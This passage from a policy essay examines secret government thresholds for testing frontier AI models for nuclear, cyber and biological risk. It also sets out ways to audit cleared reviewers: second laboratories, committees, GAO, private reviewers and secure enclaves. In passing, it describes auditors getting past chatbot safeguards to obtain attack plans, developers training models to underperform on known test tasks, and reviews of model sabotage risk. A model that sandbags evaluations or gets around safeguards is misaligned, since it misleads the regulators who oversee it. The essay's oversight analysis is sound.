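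It is uncertain how much of this system is in use. In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, described many conversations with developers but did not say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. At the end of September, six companies signed a separate White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball's headline describes that commitment as "morally binding" (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

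### Reported interventions since then

On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. The Axios article adds that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". The article relies on unnamed sources, but for this claim it gives no source and names no model. Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 might be the "several" models, although the article's emphasis on hidden regulation of unreleased models suggests there were others. The article does not establish how many models the government has stopped, or why.

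The article is more specific about cryptography. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did, but *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that all three had paused.

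The NSA is considering further restrictions on such research, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Possible rules include requiring security clearances for the work and giving the NSA a first look at the findings. Such rules would bring cryptography closer to nuclear weapons design, where private researchers can already create information that the law treats as secret.

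### The case for a secret threshold

The government has not clearly explained why it keeps so much of the system secret. Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not tell whether officials were protecting national security or avoiding advice from outside experts. An unnamed White House official told Axios only that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

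One good argument for secrecy is that detailed tests of offensive hacking could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The same concern applies to tests of what AI models know about nuclear weapons, where even a list of subjects is sensitive.

Developers can also train around a threshold they know. Suppose a model becomes "covered" if it solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and a company's new model solves 63. If the company knew the tasks, it could train the model to fail four of the ones it had solved and score 59, leaving the model almost as useful to an attacker. If it knew only the number 60, it would have to make the model worse at hacking in general, which would reduce the danger as well as the score.

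The example suggests that the tasks need more protection than the threshold. A threshold can also describe an outcome instead of a score. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold does this, and publishing it did not reveal how to make a weapon. A nuclear threshold could similarly describe assistance that would let a small state finish a weapon design much sooner, while the questions, answers and exact pass mark remained classified.

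The arguments for secrecy are weakest for the framework itself, because how long a review lasts, who keeps the logs and how the government chooses trusted partners have little to do with attacking a computer or building a bomb.

Giving the decision to a cleared body has an advantage that does not depend on keeping the threshold secret. On nuclear matters, Anthropic's executives have had to decide from summary results, whereas an official with the right clearance could read the model's answers and the intelligence first. The official could also set the threshold at the point where a real weapons programme is stuck, which no company can do.

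### Errors, drift and favouritism

Three critics with different politics objected to rules that outsiders cannot read. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the country cannot regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation said the framework "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about too much regulation, called the system a "de facto licensing regime".

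Public tests often have faults, as outside reviewers found with Anthropic's biological tests. A classified test may have equally serious faults, but only people with access can find them, and those people may all work for the agency that wrote the test.

A threshold can also change over time. Outsiders could compare the old and new wording of CB-2 because Anthropic had published both, but nobody outside the government could do this for a classified threshold. If officials raised the threshold from 60 to 70 because too many models were reaching it, and fewer models then did, outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had become less dangerous or the test more lenient.

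Favouritism is the hardest of the three to rule out, because the NSA has interests of its own. Kosiba said the agency wants access to "all the models". According to *New York Times* reporting cited by DiMolfetta, it already uses a version of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that wants a model for its own work might treat a helpful developer leniently, or label a model "covered" to get it early. The NSA is also part of the department that declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after their contract dispute, and the NSA's director decides how to classify the products of Anthropic and its competitors.

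There is no public evidence that the NSA has favoured or punished any company. But if it treated two similar models differently, the companies could not compare their results, and each might assume that the other had scored lower. The NNSA would have fewer such conflicts of interest, since it has no obvious use for a public chatbot that can explain how to design a warhead. But its laboratories buy AI products, and it needs developers' cooperation for the next test.

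Secrecy may also be spreading to unclassified work. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings. He asked them to let it publish where possible. He supported the NSA's role but argued that open findings help other researchers (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI had published evaluations of Chinese models, including findings of security weaknesses in DeepSeek's. If it stopped publishing, outsiders would lose test results they can use to judge whether a secret determination is plausible.

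### Bills that would cover nuclear and biological weapons

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already has the nuclear laboratories and the authority to handle Restricted Data. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part. The department could demand their code, training data and weights, and a company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

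The bill therefore has a public threshold for who must submit to testing. The threshold is simple to check but is a crude measure of danger, because more efficient training can produce a dangerous model with less computing power. The tests could be classified. Companies would have to take part in testing before releasing a model but would not have to pass, so the department would have no explicit power to block a company that had cooperated and received an alarming result. It would give participants formal reports on the results and propose permanent rules to Congress.

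Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if a judge agreed. The Next Web reported that the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a separate part of its draft that would override some state laws.

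A third proposal, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put oversight under civilian leadership. In a statement that Nolan quotes, its co-sponsor Lori Trahan argued that the work belongs where people can see and question it, "not buried inside the national security apparatus". Civilian control alone would not end the secrecy around testing AI for nuclear risk, since NNSA is part of a civilian department and still keeps its findings classified.

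| Arrangement | Who decides | On what evidence | How a developer could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | A classified test of cyber capability | The order provides no appeal. A developer can withhold the model but cannot refuse the label |
| Export controls of June 2026 | The Commerce Department | A report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic | Anthropic negotiated, ran its own comparison and added a safeguard |
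| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Department of Energy runs the tests, and Congress decides on permanent rules | Standardised and classified tests, with access to code, data and weights | Probably through an ordinary lawsuit against the department |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | By answering the government's case in court |

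A right to go to court is less useful to a company that cannot see the evidence. US courts faced this problem in the case of Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama ordered in 2012 to sell wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it, but did not require the government to disclose classified material.

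If courts applied the same rule to an AI model, a developer might learn which version the experts tested, how many attempts they made and whether they disabled the model's refusals. It could then show, for example, that they tested an outdated version. To show that an expert had marked a wrong answer as correct, it would need the judge to let cleared specialists examine the answers on its behalf. Without such specialists' help, judges may defer to the government on warhead physics.

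The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft would be harder to apply to nuclear weapons than to hacking. An attacker can use a software exploit the day a model supplies it. A state that obtains a missing piece of a weapon design may need years to produce the material and build the device. The government would therefore struggle to prove that catastrophe was near, even though it could not take the knowledge back. Biological weapons fall somewhere in between, depending on how much laboratory work remains. A law meant to cover all three should let a court consider how severe and irreversible the harm would be, as well as how soon it might come.

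## Ways to check a cleared reviewer without publishing secrets

People who cannot see a classified test can still learn something about its quality if someone else checks it and can report publicly. A second weapons laboratory, an outside committee, a government auditor, a congressional committee or a private reviewer with access to a company's files could each do part of the checking. Special hardware can also prove a few facts about how a test was run.

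### A second cleared team

US weapons designers already review one another's secret work. Each year the directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories assess whether the country's warheads remain safe and reliable without explosive testing. Federal law requires each director to appoint a "red team", including experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the assessment.

The same procedure would work for an AI test. If Livermore had written the questions, experts at Los Alamos could list the subjects they would have covered, without first seeing Livermore's choices. Comparing the two would check the sampling link of the validity argument. The Los Alamos experts could then check the scoring by marking some of the model's answers without seeing the original marks.

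The second group of markers would not have to mark every answer again. Suppose Livermore marks 200 answers and finds 4 that are correct and not public. Los Alamos then marks those 4 and a random 50 of the other 196. If it finds one among the 50 that Livermore missed, Livermore probably missed about four in total, as many as it found. If it finds none, Livermore could still have missed as many as nine. At 20 minutes an answer, each marker would need 18 hours, which would add little to the cost of the original test.

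Re-marking does not check the capability link, because the second team sees only the answers that the first team managed to get. To check that link, Los Alamos would have to question the model directly, which requires the developer's agreement. A developer may refuse. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute is not a weapons laboratory, but it needed the same kind of permission that a second nuclear team would need.

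The laboratories' independence is also limited. NNSA pays for all three, and their experts read much of the same classified history. The details of any disagreement would be secret, so outsiders would benefit only if NNSA disclosed that a second laboratory had checked the work and whether any serious dispute remained.

People who had no part in writing the test could also be brought in. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed this for the classified cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409, because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research centres to assess the evaluation standards, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's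 Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts, so Liu considers the extra time and cost manageable. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, which means they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

However, the centres depend on government money. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would appoint the assessors, and Liu counts the centres' working relationships with the agencies as an advantage. A centre that found the NSA's threshold badly designed would have to say so to an important customer. It could do this more easily if it reported to someone outside the department.

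Liu uses FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, as a model. The comparison is imperfect because FedRAMP's assessors check services against published security requirements, so outsiders know what a pass means. An assessor of a secret standard would also have to judge whether the standard was sensible, and could not fully explain its conclusions in public.

If the proposal were applied to nuclear risk, an independent assessor would need a sponsor other than NNSA, which sponsors Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, themselves federally funded research centres. It would also need staff with access to Restricted Data.

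### An outside committee with clearances

The best evidence that an outside committee can find serious faults in a classified risk judgement comes from biology. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a bioterrorism risk assessment, classified Secret, that ranked 28 biological agents by the danger they posed. DHS then asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the method. The council appointed 13 people, mostly from universities, with others from a defence contractor, a consulting firm and Los Alamos.

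Two years later, the committee concluded unanimously that the assessment was unsuitable for managing risk and that DHS should not build future assessments on it. Five members summarised the problems in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They wrote that the main problem was how the assessment treated terrorists' decisions. Experts estimated the probability of each choice, such as the pathogen and the target, much as an engineer estimates the probability that a pump will fail. The model multiplied these probabilities together.

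If an attack requires five choices and each has a probability of 10%, the probability of that exact attack is 1 in 100,000. If the attack would kill a million people, its expected toll is only 10 deaths. The multiplication is correct as long as the other possible attacks are weighted properly. But fixed probabilities cannot represent how a group that wants to kill as many people as possible may pick the deadliest combination, then switch to another once the government defends against it.

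The committee also found needless complexity. The disease models needed detailed inputs for which no data existed, even for anthrax, so their results looked more precise than they were. The assumptions were also hard for officials to see or change. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) adds that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted results.

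DHS (2008) disputed much of this in a technical response. It maintained that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real, and that it had not affected the results. It said its experts had considered terrorists' goals when they estimated the probabilities, and that the committee's alternative wrongly assumed terrorists would know which choices were deadliest. A simpler method that DHS had used in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. DHS also pointed out that the committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, had been promoting his own model at conferences as the best solution.

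Outsiders can follow the argument about terrorists' decisions because it concerns the method. A model meant to guide spending on defences has to show how attackers would respond to them, and on that point the committee had the stronger case. The argument about arithmetic is much harder to settle from outside because it depends on details of an assessment that DHS only partly declassified.

The committee had been far less critical at first. It wrote the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) after two days of briefings, without having read the assessment, and thought the method was mostly consistent with accepted practice in fields such as nuclear reactor safety. It said it changed its view because of what it found in the full document. DHS replied that its records showed copies going to Parnell and another member in October 2006, months before the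 interim report came out. Whoever was at fault, a committee that had stopped after the briefings would have given a flawed assessment a fairly good review. When outside experts are said to have "reviewed" a nuclear test of an AI model, it matters whether they read the questions and answers or only heard a presentation.

The review also gave DHS some power over its critics. The department received the draft in January 2008 to check it for secrets, and the public version was due on 26 September. Under DHS procedure, the people who had produced the original material did the first security check, and they returned their results with a long rebuttal of the committee's conclusions. A classification officer who did not work on the assessment should decide what to remove, by a fixed deadline, though it is reasonable to let the agency correct factual errors.

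DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, which left it to decide which ones qualified. By the time it made that promise, it had also produced the next assessment. A committee that takes two years is too slow to check the determination for a single AI model, since Anthropic released a new model every month or two in 2026. Such a committee could still check the method that NNSA uses for all models. Parnell and colleagues wanted DHS to set up a permanent panel of senior experts, which would have suited a changing assessment better than a single review would.

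In March 2012, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity withdrew its objection to full publication of two papers on H5N1 bird flu in ferrets. Its members had first read revised manuscripts and heard a classified briefing. One revision made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board voted unanimously to support publishing one paper in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing the other.

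Outsiders could not tell how much the secret briefing had influenced the vote, because the manuscripts had changed at the same time. One dissenting member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to officials that the agenda favoured publication and that the briefing had been of little use. The public learned more from his letter and the divided vote than it would have from a consensus statement, and neither revealed anything about how to alter a virus. A panel reviewing a nuclear determination could likewise publish its vote and let dissenting members state in general terms which step in the argument they doubted.

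### Auditors and Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested chatbots without telling their developers. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes how GAO staff spent part of that spring asking Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini for help with attacks. Two of the systems gave usable information about building and setting off a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two about attacking the electrical grid. It took staff less than 12 hours with each system. Safeguards responded in every case, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but staff got around them with common techniques.

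GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The auditors assigned the systems to the two scenarios at random and ran each test once. All four attempts succeeded, which suggests an average success rate above about 47% if the attempts are comparable, but one attempt per system is too few to rank the companies. GAO did not reveal which system produced which plan, and it gave its findings to the companies on request.

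GAO found that the systems could assemble existing information into a plan in hours instead of weeks or months. The test had no comparison group, so the time saved is an estimate. It concerned bombs and power lines and used the public versions of the models, so it casts doubt on claims that safeguards reliably stop dangerous requests but does not show whether a model knows how to design a nuclear weapon.

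Covert testing avoids one problem that cleared reviewers face, which is that a model running in a classified system gets many clues that it is being tested. GAO's staff could look like ordinary customers, and the companies had no chance to prepare. Auditors could test a nuclear classifier the same way if NNSA gave them prompts that were safe to enter on a company's servers.

GAO could also audit NNSA's testing. It has cleared staff, regularly examines NNSA's weapons programmes, and can write a classified report with a shorter public version. Its auditors could compare the model version in NNSA's records with the released one, count the attempts, and check whether anyone changed the marking rules after seeing the scores. These checks would mainly test the capability and scoring links. The auditors would have to hire specialists to judge whether the questions were good, and most qualified people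 have worked for the laboratories.

Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, although their staff need clearances. Committees that oversee NNSA can question its officials in closed sessions, demand documents, and withhold money until they get answers. They could also require NNSA to report to them every year on its AI tests. The repeal of the 2024 memorandum ended a similar report to the President.

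A committee can contradict an agency in public, but doing so takes great effort. In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a roughly 500-page summary of its investigation into the CIA's interrogation programme. The committee found that the agency had repeatedly misled the White House and Congress. The investigation had taken more than five years, including eight months of arguing with the executive branch about what to black out, and the full report of more than 6,000 pages is still secret. Legislators could use emails and cables to judge what officials had done and said, but few of them could judge a calculation about a warhead. For NNSA's tests, a committee is therefore best placed to ask whether the agency did the work and whether anyone pressed it to soften a result.

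### An uncleared reviewer with private access

Companies can show outside reviewers unpublished material. SecureBio, which wrote virology questions for Anthropic's tests, has reviewed one of the company's Risk Reports. In its review, SecureBio said that a third party would need the unpublished data behind a determination and answers to follow-up questions to reach its own public conclusions. SecureBio knows the subject well, and two of its staff helped write the reporting standard STREAM with McCaslin and colleagues. But a reviewer that also supplies tests may judge the value of its own questions.

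The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in this way. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. With both versions, a reviewer can judge whether the cuts make the public text misleading and report that judgement without repeating what was cut. In March 2026, for a review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers, METR received the passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal Anthropic team's critique. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

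This kind of access can produce a more useful result than approval or rejection. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. In terms of the validity argument, the determination was probably right, but the earlier links did not support it. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and explained how they differed.

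For a nuclear review, Anthropic could give an uncleared reviewer only its own records and the summary results and guidance it gets from NNSA. The reviewer could still check which model version NNSA received and when, whether Anthropic followed the guidance, and whether the system card described the result fairly. This would check the determination link from the company's side, where a careless or self-interested summary could do as much damage as a bad test. The review would require only a few weeks of experts' time and a confidentiality agreement.

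But the company usually chooses the reviewer and decides what the reviewer sees. A body that can order a review against the company's wishes would be a stronger check. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board, can demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports, but The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the trust had not done so.

### Secure enclaves

Every arrangement so far requires one side to trust another with its secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that developers resist handing over a model because training the most advanced commercial ones cost tens of millions of dollars and a stolen copy could threaten national security. Evaluators do not want developers to see their questions. A secure enclave is meant to protect both sides. It is a sealed-off part of a computer chip that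 keeps data encrypted, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. It worked as follows:

1. Each side stored its asset, a model or a set of questions, on its own server, along with a fake version that had the same format.
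2. A researcher used the fake versions to write the testing software.
3. Both sides read the software, agreed on who would receive the results, and signed their approval.
4. The chip produced a signed fingerprint of the software it had loaded. This step is called attestation. Both sides could check that the fingerprint matched the software they had approved.
5. Each side sent its real asset to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave ran the test, delivered the results to the researcher and shut down.

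The whole process took 28 minutes. Moving the assets and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. But the model and questions only stood in for secret ones. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's full design, which a developer would normally want to hide.

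In August 2026 Google DeepMind used the same software with real secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the nonprofit AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) recommends the method for highly sensitive tests, including those run by governments.

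For nuclear questions, a weapons laboratory could install enclave hardware in its own classified system, and the developer could send its model there in encrypted form. The laboratory could then question the model without being able to copy it, which might persuade developers to hand over newer models sooner. This is more promising than an enclave on a company's cloud, which would not be enough because encryption alone does not make a computer an approved place for Restricted Data.

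If the hardware works as designed, attestation proves that the approved software ran with particular files. Outsiders could then check that the reviewers had tested the released model, if the developer published the model's fingerprint. A helpful-only version has different weights and so a different fingerprint, so the developer would also have to prove how the two versions were related. Anyone relying on attestation also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves, for instance by measuring how long computations took, and Trask and colleagues warn that linking many chips gives attackers more to measure.

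Fingerprints can also show that nobody changed a test to get a convenient result. Before testing, NNSA could add random data to its question file, so that nobody could confirm a guess about the contents, and publish the file's fingerprint. Years later, a cleared committee could recompute the fingerprint from the file. If it matched the published one, the committee would know that the questions had not changed.

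### The example of warhead verification

Arms control researchers faced a similar problem before AI evaluators did. Under a disarmament treaty, an inspector might need to confirm that an object awaiting destruction is a real warhead without learning how it is built. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

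The method compares the object with a reference warhead by firing neutrons through each at a bank of detectors. The pattern of neutrons that get through would reveal the design, so the host country secretly preloads every detector with a count that cancels it out. If 300 neutrons should reach one detector through a real warhead and 450 should reach the next, the host preloads them with 700 and 550 respectively. For a real warhead, every detector then shows about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the pattern. If a fake let 450 neutrons through to the first detector, the total would be 1,150, which would stand out because random variation is only about 32 either way.

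The host could try to cheat by preloading that detector with 550 to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object. If the set made for the fake is used on the reference, the total is 850, which exposes the fraud. The host has a 50% chance of escaping in each round, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping in all of ten rounds. In 2016 researchers demonstrated the comparison with arrangements of metal cubes.

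The method proves only that the two objects match. If the reference is a dummy, every identical dummy will pass as a warhead. Inspectors therefore need some other reason to trust the reference, such as having picked it at random from a deployed missile.

Secure enclaves have the same limitation. If NNSA's questions covered only textbook reactor physics, an enclave would still prove that a particular model had answered them, but the result would be nearly worthless. Neither technique can show that the questions were good or that the experts marked the answers correctly, so someone who knows the secrets has to read the questions and marked answers to judge that.

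### Comparing the checks

| Check | Who does it, and what they see | Links it tests | Cost | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second laboratory | Weapons experts, with the questions and answers | Sampling and scoring, and capability if they also question the model | Days for re-marking, weeks for a new test | Both laboratories have the same blind spots and the same sponsor |
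| Federally funded research centre | Cleared technical staff, with the standard and the test method | Sampling and determination | Moderate, since secure facilities exist | The centre avoids criticising the government that pays it |
| Outside cleared committee | Experts from several fields, with the full record | All five, but for the method more than for one model | One to two years | It sees only briefings, or the agency delays its report |
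| GAO | Auditors, with agency records or ordinary user accounts | Capability and scoring, as well as safeguards | Months | Auditors lack the expertise to judge the questions |
| Congressional committee | Legislators and cleared staff, with briefings and documents | Determination, mainly whether anyone distorted it | Low for a briefing, years for an investigation | Members lose interest, or cannot publish what they find |
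| Uncleared private reviewer | A nonprofit, with the company's unpublished files | Determination, and part of capability | Weeks | The company never received the classified evidence |
| Secure enclave | Hardware and software that both sides have approved | Part of capability: which model and questions the test used | Little computing time, but new equipment and approvals | The questions are poor, or someone breaks the hardware |

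A committee can judge whether a method is sound, but it is too slow to use for each release. An enclave takes only minutes, but it can only identify the model. NNSA could sensibly combine a standing cleared panel to review the method, a second laboratory to re-mark a sample of answers for each important model, and an uncleared reviewer to check what the company does with the result.

### Questions to ask about a cleared determination

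An agency or company can answer most of these questions without revealing a secret:

- Which version of the model did the reviewers test, when, and with its refusals removed?
- Did the reviewers deliver scores, a view on uplift or a determination, and who drew the final conclusion?
- Who outside the team that wrote the questions has read them?
- Did a second expert mark the answers independently, and how often did the two disagree?
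- How many separate attempts did the reviewers make, and with which tools?
- What did they compare the model's help with?
- Which result would have changed the conclusion, and did they decide that before the test?
- Could anyone who has seen the full record say publicly that the conclusion is wrong?
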